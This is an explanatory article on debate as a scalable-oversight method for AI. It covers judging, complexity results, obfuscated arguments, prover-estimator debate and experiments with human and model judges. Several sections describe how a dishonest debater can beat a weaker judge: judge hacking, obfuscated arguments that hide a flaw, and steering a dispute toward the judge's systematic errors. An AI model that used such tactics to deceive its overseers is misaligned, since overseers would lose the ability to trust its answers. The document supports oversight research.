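# How to Judge a Debate Between Reasoners: Weighing Arguments, Discounting Consensus, and Using Debate to Oversee AI

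## What a judged debate is and what the judge decides

In a judged debate, two reasoners argue for different answers to a question in front of a judge. The judge, who often knows less about the subject than either of them, decides which answer is correct. Courts and debating societies have long used versions of this procedure. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method, and researchers have since studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

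Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, staged disputes about science and technology for readers with no expertise in the topics. One dispute was over whether Frontier, an American supercomputer, became the world's first public exascale computer in 2022, able to perform a billion billion calculations per second, or the first public petascale computer, which would make it roughly a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, took one side each. Each wrote three turns of at most 100 words, and neither could concede. The copy on the petascale side had to argue throughout as if nobody had yet built an exascale machine, which is false. The person judging picked an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before reading the exchange, and did both again afterwards. They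 couldn't measure the computer's speed themselves, so they had to rely on what they already knew and at most 600 words of argument.

The two copies of Claude are the debaters. A debater is a person or AI model that argues for an answer before the judge. The judge is the person, AI model or panel that hears the debate and decides which answer is correct, and this decision is called the verdict. To test whether opposition between debaters helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Carro and colleagues ran consultancies on the same questions, with the adviser defending the true statement in one run and the false one in another. The judge could question the adviser between rounds. But when a lone adviser argues for the petascale answer, the judge has to come up with any objections.

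Supervisors of AI systems want such a procedure because much of a model's training consists of rewarding answers that a person or another model has marked as good. If the marker cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the training rewards the wrong things. Endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone.

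In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) doubt that having a model explain its answer is enough. Language models now give people arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as long derivations, and reading such an argument does not settle whether to accept its conclusion. The explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached the answer. In a fact-checking study that Zhang and colleagues cite, explanations from language models made people faster but also led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong. Debate adds an opponent with comparable knowledge whose job is to find faults in the argument.

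### Who argued better, and which answer is true

At the end of a debate, a judge can decide who argued better or which answer is true. Here, "verdict" means only a decision about which answer is true.

In the experiment on Frontier, Carro and colleagues told the debaters that "winning the game is the primary objective". They asked AI judges to evaluate the quality of the arguments and determine which statement was correct, but the answer form had room only for the correct statement and a confidence score. The petascale debater may well argue more tidily and catch the opponent in a careless phrase. A judge could then name that debater the better arguer and, without contradiction, still decide for exascale. A dishonest debater can also exploit the gap between who argued better and which statement is correct through judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors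 instead of by being right.

In some formats, the judge hardly needs to ask who argued better. Elasky and colleagues studied proposer-critic debate, in which one model proposes an answer and another assesses or attacks it. Their critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win or both could lose. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge has no contest to score but should still rule against both.

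University debaters have worked out detailed rules for judging who argued better. The World Universities Debating Championships' *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) describes a format with four teams of two speakers, two teams on each side. The teams learn the motion and their positions fifteen minutes before they speak, and the judges then rank them from first to fourth. A team wins by being persuasive about what its side has to prove. So that persuasiveness doesn't depend on who is judging, judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads newspapers closely, has no specialist knowledge and holds no opinion yet on the motion.

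Judges who reason as this imagined voter may draw on the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, but not on the details of Iraqi troop movements. They should discount an unexplained technical example that the voter wouldn't understand, even if they understand it themselves. A claim that is neither wildly implausible nor contradictory earns some credit unless another team rebuts it. If all the teams agree, even implicitly, on what makes a policy good, judges accept that criterion. Judges supply their own analysis only as a last resort, mainly when teams had no chance to answer each other. The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC) similarly train judges to set aside their opinion of the motion and judge the debate that took place.

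For a competition this makes sense. The teams did not choose their sides, so a judge who ruled on the truth of the motion would in effect be picking the winner by chance. The rules also do not reward every kind of persuasion. The imagined voter sees through sophistry and fallacy, so a judge may not award a win to rabble-rousing on the grounds that it would have fooled the voter.

A judge who wants the truth about Frontier would still be wrong to adopt the championships' rules. If the judge remembers reading about petascale computers some years before 2022, that memory nearly refutes the claim that Frontier was the first one. The championships' rules would class the memory as specialist knowledge and require the judge to ignore it, even though it may be the best evidence anyone in the room has.

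The rule about unrebutted claims causes a different problem. With 100 words a turn, a debater who faces five false claims may have space to answer only two. The other three go unanswered because of the word limit, not because they are true. Accepting whatever the debaters agree on is also risky, especially when they are copies of one model and are likely to share its mistakes.

Setting one's own views aside still has some merit, even when the aim is truth. Carro and colleagues chose topics that few lay people know well, and before any argument their human judges picked the right statement 48.49% of the time on average, about chance with two options. A judge loses little by discarding such an opinion. AI judges lose more, since they were right 79.58% of the time before the debate when given no special instructions. In the main experiments, the researchers assigned these models a belief about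 the topic, sometimes a false one, and told them to rely only on that belief and the arguments, not on their general knowledge. This is close to the debating rule, and it makes sense in an experiment because it helps isolate what the debate itself contributes. A supervisor who needs the right answer doesn't have that reason to discard the judge's opinion. The supervisor needs an estimate of how far to trust that opinion on the question at hand, which a blanket rule cannot provide.

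Some of the competitive rules still help a judge who is trying to find the truth. Judges at the championships give no weight to accent or wit, and they track each important argument to see whether anyone answered it.

### The judge's own opinion and other people's

Setting one's views aside, or declining to, presupposes that one can tell which views are one's own. Three terms help here.

An independent impression is what a person would believe from the evidence and arguments alone. The person may consider other people's reasons without counting the mere fact that they hold an opinion as evidence. For example, a judge forms an independent impression by reading the exchange about Frontier and concluding from the arguments that the exascale answer is 70% likely.

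An all-things-considered belief is what a person believes after also taking other people's opinions into account. If the same judge learns that nine out of ten other readers chose petascale and drops to 50%, that 50% is the judge's all-things-considered belief.

Testimony is a statement the judge accepts because of who makes it, not because the judge has checked it. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If an AI model reports that it is, and the organiser believes this because the model is usually right, the organiser is relying on testimony. The organiser could instead pick one of the schedule's requirements at random and check it against the fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of its J requirements, this check exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. For a schedule with 200 requirements and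 a single conflict, the probability is half a percent, so an organiser who has made one check and found no problem is still taking nearly the whole schedule on trust.

The phrase "independent impression" comes from a discussion on Overcoming Bias, a group blog about reasoning. A commenter, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for the opinion each person held before factoring in the opinions of others. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, asked readers for one. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and others seconded it, but no clear consensus emerged at the time, according to *Independent impression*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. Finney gave a practical example of why the distinction matters. When people call out guesses at the number of beans in a jar one after another, they adjust to the guesses they have heard, perhaps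 without realising it, and their answers are less accurate than when everyone writes a guess down.

A year later Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, recommended that people keep "individual impressions" separate from "beliefs", and credited the idea to Nelson. They hoped this would stop groups from treating their own opinions, repeated back to them, as new evidence, and would spare people the heavy burden of repeating only what they had personally checked. But their definition of an impression was stricter than Finney's, because it admitted only evidence that a person had verified. The judge of the Frontier debate has verified none of the facts, and so has almost no impression by that standard. Finney's version suits a judged debate better because it excludes other people's agreement but keeps the arguments.

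Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, liked the proposal but doubted that anyone could draw the line between impressions and beliefs. He commented that there is "a whole range of indirection", from someone who has just looked a fact up in an encyclopedia to someone who vaguely remembers doing so long ago, and that it is unclear whether either holds an impression or a belief. This seems right, and it applies to most of what a judge knows. Even the memory of an article about petascale computers is testimony from whoever wrote it. A procedure can still fix the line at a moment by having judges write down an opinion before they hear what other judges or the wider public think. That opinion will not be perfectly independent, since two judges who read the same newspaper may share its errors, but it will not be a copy of the other judges' verdicts.

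### Judged debate and multi-agent discussion

AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a procedure that has no judge, *multi-agent debate*, which is less confusingly called multi-agent discussion. As *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) formulates it, several copies of a language model answer a question separately. Each copy then sees all the answers from that round, including its own, and revises its answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. Suppose three of five copies first answer that Frontier is exascale and two answer that it is petascale. If one of the two switches after seeing the other answers, the group ends at four to one and outputs exascale.

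In multi-agent discussion, participants exchange views in turn and vote. Nobody defends an assigned answer, and nobody outside the group rules on it. Elasky and colleagues therefore distinguish it from judged debate, in which participants present arguments to someone whose task is to decide. Researchers compare judged debate with consultancy, but they compare multi-agent discussion with a simple count of the participants' first answers, as in *Debate or Vote* (2025). The theory of when discussion improves on that count is unsettled. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one model in which it can and another in which it leaves expected accuracy unchanged. Results for multi-agent discussion, good or bad, are therefore little evidence about whether judged debate works.

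A judged debate and a multi-agent discussion can occur together, however. In some experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of three or seven AI judges read a judged debate and then deliberate over three rounds. The deliberation was itself a multi-agent discussion, with each judge seeing what the others thought.

### What judges should contribute themselves

In each of these arrangements, the judge personally works out some things and takes others on somebody's word. The central question about judged debate is which things judges should assess themselves and which they should accept from others.

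A judge who defers too much to others can waste the debate. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger debater model with a weaker judge model, on programming and logic problems whose right answers they could establish. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those two, the judge models tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of checking it, and their rate of verifying anything fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from deference.

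Yet a judge who used only what they could verify would have very little to say about Frontier. They can check whether the petascale debater ever answered a particular objection, but they have to rely on someone else for how fast the machine ran, and they have to decide whom to trust. Agreement among other people can be good evidence when they reached it separately.

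## Why a judge can settle a dispute between reasoners who know more

A judge can check few of the facts in a technical dispute, but a well-designed debate may require the judge to check only one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on this possibility. Two AI debaters take turns making short statements. Each challenge narrows the dispute to a smaller part of the original question, until the debaters disagree about something a person can check directly.

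Their first example is a choice of holiday. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, recommend Alaska and Bali respectively. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for each destination is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, but the debate follows a single branch, so the judge hears nothing about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. One branch is good evidence about the whole tree only when both debaters choose the best reply they can find at every turn. Similarly, an amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end.

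### Ten splits of a sum

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the sum of 1,024 numbers on a printed list, and the judge is willing to look up only one number. The true total is 51,200. Alice says it is 51,300, and Bob says she is wrong.

Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and she gives 25,700 for the first and 25,600 for the second. The judge confirms that these add up to 51,300. Because the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob, who has added up the numbers himself, says it is the first. Alice then splits those 512 numbers into two groups of 256 and gives a subtotal for each, and Bob again says which one is wrong. They keep halving the disputed part until, after ten splits, it is a single number. Suppose Alice has claimed that the 307th number is 150. The judge looks it up and finds that it is 50.

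Even if Alice spread her error over many entries, every split would give Bob at least one false subtotal to challenge. If her total were correct, she could give every subtotal truthfully, and the last entry would match the list whichever halves Bob attacked. The judge does ten small additions and looks up one number, whereas checking the total without the debate would take 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would need twenty splits. When Bob wins, the judge learns that Alice's total is wrong, but not what the right total is. To test Bob's total, the judge would need a second debate with the roles reversed.

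When Alice wins, the judge accepts 1,023 numbers without looking at them. The judge has more than Alice's word to rely on, because Bob wanted to defeat her, could add, and still found no false half to attack. This inference depends on Bob's motive and ability, and on the judge reading the last number correctly.

Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one debater who writes a large change to a program and another who reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes the step that calls a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. The judge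 can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

The judge may not need to understand the claim that remains. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice has to name the first mistake, so she can't move on to another if that accusation fails. The dispute comes down to whether one statement follows from three others that both debaters accept, and a careful reader can sometimes see that it does without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they left open whether people could judge such steps reliably.

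Narrowing also requires treating unanswered points differently. Competitive debaters lose credit for arguments they leave unanswered, but Bob needs to expose only one false subtotal. That is fair when a conclusion depends on every step. It is less fair when Alice has combined several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case, because exposing one weak piece does little to refute the whole. Here Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

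### The complexity result

Computer scientists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, and Irving and colleagues used this classification to measure what a debate could achieve. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system supplies an answer with evidence the judge can check, the judge can settle questions in NP. A completed sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to produce. Each further turn of argument and reply extends the range of questions the judge can settle. If the number of turns can also grow as a fixed power of the question's length, that range reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

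One such problem is to count the prime numbers among all numbers of up to n binary digits. There are 2^n of these numbers, too many to test individually when n is large. In a debate, Alice states the count for the whole range and for each half, and Bob picks a half whose count he disputes. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after n splits the judge has only one number to test.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without error. Whoever sets up the debate can choose that procedure to suit the problem, whereas human judges come with their own habits of reasoning. Debaters must also be unable to falsify the evidence they finally show. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect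 real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude from it that a judge may be able to supervise reasoning that the judge couldn't do alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They count the judge's queries, each of which reads one bit (a 0 or 1) of the question or the transcript. In their main technique, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of her computation in advance, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the two values that feed into it. For the sum, Alice would write down all 1,023 additions and Bob would name one of them, which takes ten bits. In general, a computation with s elementary steps needs at most log₂(s) + 3 queries: log₂(s) to read which step Bob has named, one to read its result and two to read its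 inputs.

If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't do much better than this, because a question of n bits requires at least about log₂(n) queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. That is closer to the minimum than to a general estimate, because the number of queries also grows with the size of the computation the judge would otherwise have to run on the transcript. If that computation takes a trillion steps, their formula allows up to 43 queries, which is still very few.

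Cross-examination saves the judge time but makes more work for the debaters, since Alice has to write out everything. The proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a small number of queries is still enough when debaters have realistic limits, and whether debates between actual language models show the same pattern.

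### The first experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold useful debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six random pixels. Two debaters, both search algorithms, saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't alter them.

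The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the pictures. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was demanding because the honest debater got credit for a picture only if it beat each of the nine possible lies.

The liar had to name the false digit before either side revealed a pixel. Without that rule, the honest side's success with six pixels fell to 74.4%, since the liar could wait to see which wrong answer the pixels made plausible. This supports the idea that commitments make short debates informative. The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of opposition, because it compared debate with random pixels, not with pixels chosen by a single adviser. A lone honest adviser might have done just as well. Later researchers tested debate against a single adviser, using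 a hidden text instead of a hidden picture.

### An older argument from economics

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between parties with a stake in a decision gives the decision-maker all the relevant information. The parties in their analysis supply verifiable information, so they can withhold a document but can't forge one.

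Some decision-makers don't need the competition. They know which facts matter and what each party wants, so they can treat silence as bad news. If a seller won't show the inspection report, for example, it is probably poor. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is less well informed or doesn't reason this way. But it can make up for these shortcomings if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' welfare. Milgrom and Roberts found that in other settings, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical decision-maker.

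Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, considered those conditions restrictive and analysed a more general case, in which the parties also choose what to investigate. They argue that competition helps because any party can add to the information the others reveal, but nobody can take information away. In their model, more competition never makes the possible outcomes less informative overall. If two parties are completely opposed, all the information is revealed, provided their payoffs meet a technical condition. The model assumes that investigations are free and that each party can carry out any investigation. More competition can still leave the decision-maker worse off if it changes which facts emerge and the new set is neither more nor less informative than the old one.

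A zero-sum debate gives the debaters opposed interests by design. Proposer-critic debates in which both models can win do so less reliably. Verifiability is the harder condition to meet, because an AI debater can assert something false. Narrowing the dispute can help the judge catch this. The judge can't verify Alice's subtotals, but a chain of challenges leads from them to a number the judge can look up.

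### When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

In the sum example, Bob could always tell which half was false. In other debates, he may know that Alice's conclusion is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

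Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that people could construct arguments like this about ordinary physics problems. They tested debate with human debaters, and with judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics, such as evasive answers and ambiguous statements whose meaning shifted later. They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments known to contain a flaw that neither the honest debater nor the judge can locate.

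They give a method in formal logic by which Alice can defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". If A is false, her first assertion is false. If A is true, her second is false, because an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, and Bob doesn't know which. Alice can defend each assertion in the same way with another such statement, which produces four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Ten splits exposed the lie about the sum because Bob could recognise a false half, but here they hide the lie because he has to guess.

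The judge can't rule against everyone who presents a long argument that nobody can fully check, because honest arguments can look the same. An honest expert may need dozens of steps to explain a physics result to a layperson, and one bad step could ruin the explanation. A dishonest opponent can then claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one debater vouch for it and the other doubt it, and checks some steps without finding a mistake.

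Experts are in this position more often than it might seem. A physicist may recognise from long experience that one approach to a problem will work and another will get messy. That experience can be a good reason for confidence, but the judge cannot check it. The argument the physicist can write out for a layperson may be structured quite differently from the reasoning that convinced them, and their expertise may not help them find a flaw in an opponent's written argument.

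Barnes and Christiano concluded that the PSPACE result no longer applies when the debaters have limited computing power. In the worst case, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could write out in full and have checked. This is a serious objection to using debate to supervise systems that know much more than the judge, though the experimental evidence for it is thin. In the discussion below the post, the researchers said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments.

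### Writing everything out, or estimating where the flaw lies

One reply is to accept the limit. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced a form of debate in which a debater has to write out the complete argument in enough detail for a person to judge. The opponent then looks for a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't use the prime number trick, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. An honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, which the 2018 theorem did not guarantee.

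The drawback is length, because the programmer in the earlier example would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a system may have a short route to its answer in its own terms, while the version a person can judge has too many steps to write down. Requiring the whole argument also gives up the advantage of narrowing, which was that nobody had to produce it.

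Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, still narrows the dispute, but Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks it is that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and she breaks the claim into sub-claims that would settle it.
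3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. The scoring rule compares what these probabilities imply for the claim with the figure Bob gave for it before. If the two disagree and Alice has named the direction of the error correctly, she gains in proportion to the gap. If she has named the wrong direction, she loses. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
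5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat the process on it from step 2. In the last round, the scoring rule compares Bob's probability with a human judgement.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with four sub-claims, all of which would have to be true. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to point to the false one, so he would guess wrong and lose three times out of four. Under the new rules, he can say that the claim is false, that exactly one sub-claim is false, and that each has a 75% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so Alice can't profit from a contradiction between them. She can pick a sub-claim and bet that 75% is too low, but she would gain 25 points three times in four and lose 75 points one time in four, for an average gain of zero. Bob therefore wins under the new rules even though neither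 debater can locate the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose estimates she can't meaningfully exploit and who needs only modestly more computation than she does. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, so Alice has to break each claim into only a few parts. The proof constructs Bob with a learning procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and real training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

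This protection also limits honest provers, because Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by expressing slight doubt about many sub-claims. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. A critic would have to overturn 100 of the 400 to remove the majority. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all 600 studies to be sound has a ρ of 600, and a 1% doubt about each study could leave no confidence in it.

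The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by limiting the error in each sub-claim without conditioning on the others.

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects them. In training, this error is better than rewarding a false claim, because it only withholds a reward. But the restriction excludes much of mathematics, where a proof can depend on every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical sub-claims with computer-checked proofs and use prover-estimator debate only for conclusions that rest on uncertain evidence.

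Even then, the guarantee is that honest answers earn more on average over many debates, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The reward gap also shrinks as debates get longer. With ρ equal to 4 and five rounds, training would need on the order of 4⁵, or about a thousand, debates to produce a useful signal.

### When the judge errs predictably

All these protocols end with a human judgement, and the sum example shows how a single flaw in that judgement can decide the debate. A judge might read 1,023 of the entries correctly but always read the 307th as 150 when it is 50. This judge would score 99.9% on a test of random entries. But if Alice knows about the weakness, she can put her whole error of 100 in that entry. Bob truthfully leads the dispute there, and the judge confirms the lie, so Alice can win every debate about this list.

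Something similar happened in the experiment with handwritten digits. The judge's errors were scattered over the digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates, successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. The rules probably contributed. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest one couldn't show the judge a dark spot where an 8 would have had ink.

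Random errors are less dangerous. If a judge misreads any entry one time in ten, independently on each attempt, the majority of five readings is wrong less than 1% of the time. Asking again doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake each time. People have consistent biases, such as the confirmation bias that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examine in *Confirmation Bias*. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent's best reply might rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

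*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) treats the full argument as a very long computation that uses a person's answer wherever it needs a human judgement. It models those answers as noisy, so the person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Nobody could run the whole computation, so debate serves as a shortcut to its result. The outcome is safe only if the computation is safe despite the person's errors and training by debate leads to the answers the computation would have given.

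Debate can't repair human biases that make the long computation endorse a harmful answer, and perfect debaters will only reach that answer faster. The computation therefore needs its own safeguards. It can consult people enough times to average out noise, and its designers can decide when to ask them, whether they hear counterarguments first and how to train them. A protocol might also tolerate some systematic errors if they are rare enough. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone would decide what error rate, written ε, to assume. The judge with one bad entry shows why this is hard, since an average error rate doesn't reveal whether a debater can steer the dispute to the questions the judge gets wrong.

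The problem is worst where nobody has clear criteria for a good answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that research on making AI systems safe contains many such tasks, and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. They also doubt that existing forms of debate can handle these tasks, because such debates have no good way to combine evidence that shares a source of error. Suppose all 400 favourable drug studies relied on the same faulty laboratory test. A debate that narrows to a single study may show that the study reported its results correctly, but the judge will still not know that the other 399 have the same defect.

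### When the debaters outgrow the judge

A debater who is much stronger than the opponent may tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Developers can prevent this by having a model debate a copy of itself. They can't remove the gap between the debaters and the judge, because the purpose of the debate is to help the judge evaluate systems that know more than the judge does.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and estimates how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the ability of each. The model uses Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts how often each player wins. An overseer 200 points behind would win about 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind about 9%. These scores measure skill at the oversight game itself. As a system's general ability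 rises, this skill stays flat at first because the system is too weak to play, then climbs steadily, and levels off when more ability no longer helps.

If the middle part of the curve is nearly flat, general ability adds little to a debater's skill at deceiving the judge, so a weak judge can supervise a much stronger debater. If it is steep, a small gap in ability is enough to defeat the judge. Engels validated the approach on a version of the simple strategy game Nim, then found that curves of this kind approximate performance in four games, including debate.

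Engels also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but each added step can also fail. For example, if the final system is 400 points above the first overseer and the rules of the game give each overseer a 400-point advantage, supervising the final system directly succeeds 50% of the time. The chance that every step succeeds is about 58% with two equal steps, about 56% with three and about 52% with four. Without the advantage, two steps would succeed about 6% of the time, compared with about 9% for one.

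## Choosing the form of the debate

The proofs leave open most of the rules of an actual debate, including how many advisers the judge hears, who picks their sides, whether they speak in turn, how much they may write and what the judge may read. Researchers arrived at today's usual rules by trial and error, in experiments that began with questions about science-fiction stories.

### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

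In one of these stories, an alien ship carries a group of people through space against their will, and readers must identify the ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters; the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased, and argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

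*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate on questions from QuALITY, a collection of hard reading-comprehension questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. Fourteen hired writers argued for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments did not help further, and a quarter of the workers surveyed afterwards said they mistrusted the arguments. The writers had worked separately, so they did not respond to each other's arguments.

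Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a reply to each argument and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. When the judges saw only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. This small loss was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the scoring favoured abstaining below 75% confidence.

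A year later, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story. The debaters could read it and reveal up to 250 characters of it per turn, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges did about as well with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 repeated quotations it had already used, and it lied unconvincingly. Judges were right more often when the AI adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

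In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got hidden-text debates to work with language models. Their best debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For a GPT-4-Turbo judge, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

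*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this would hold on other tasks, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strengths judged.

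On the reading tasks, every judge except the weakest answered better with debate than alone. On the text-only tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made the weakest judge worse. It also hurt Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge.

### What the judge may read

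The experiments differ in many ways, but hidden information explains much of the pattern. Judges who can't see the story begin with almost no opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so nearly everything the judge knew by the end came from the debaters. Judges in the two-turn experiment started from a 75% success rate.

Hiding the text from the judge also lets honest debaters prove part of their case by quoting it. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program checked each quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. Without this check, a debater could invent a plot in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to notice. Model judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote. They were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could do both, because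 prose gave the dishonest side more ways to mislead. This fits the earlier finding that quotations helped readers but arguments didn't.

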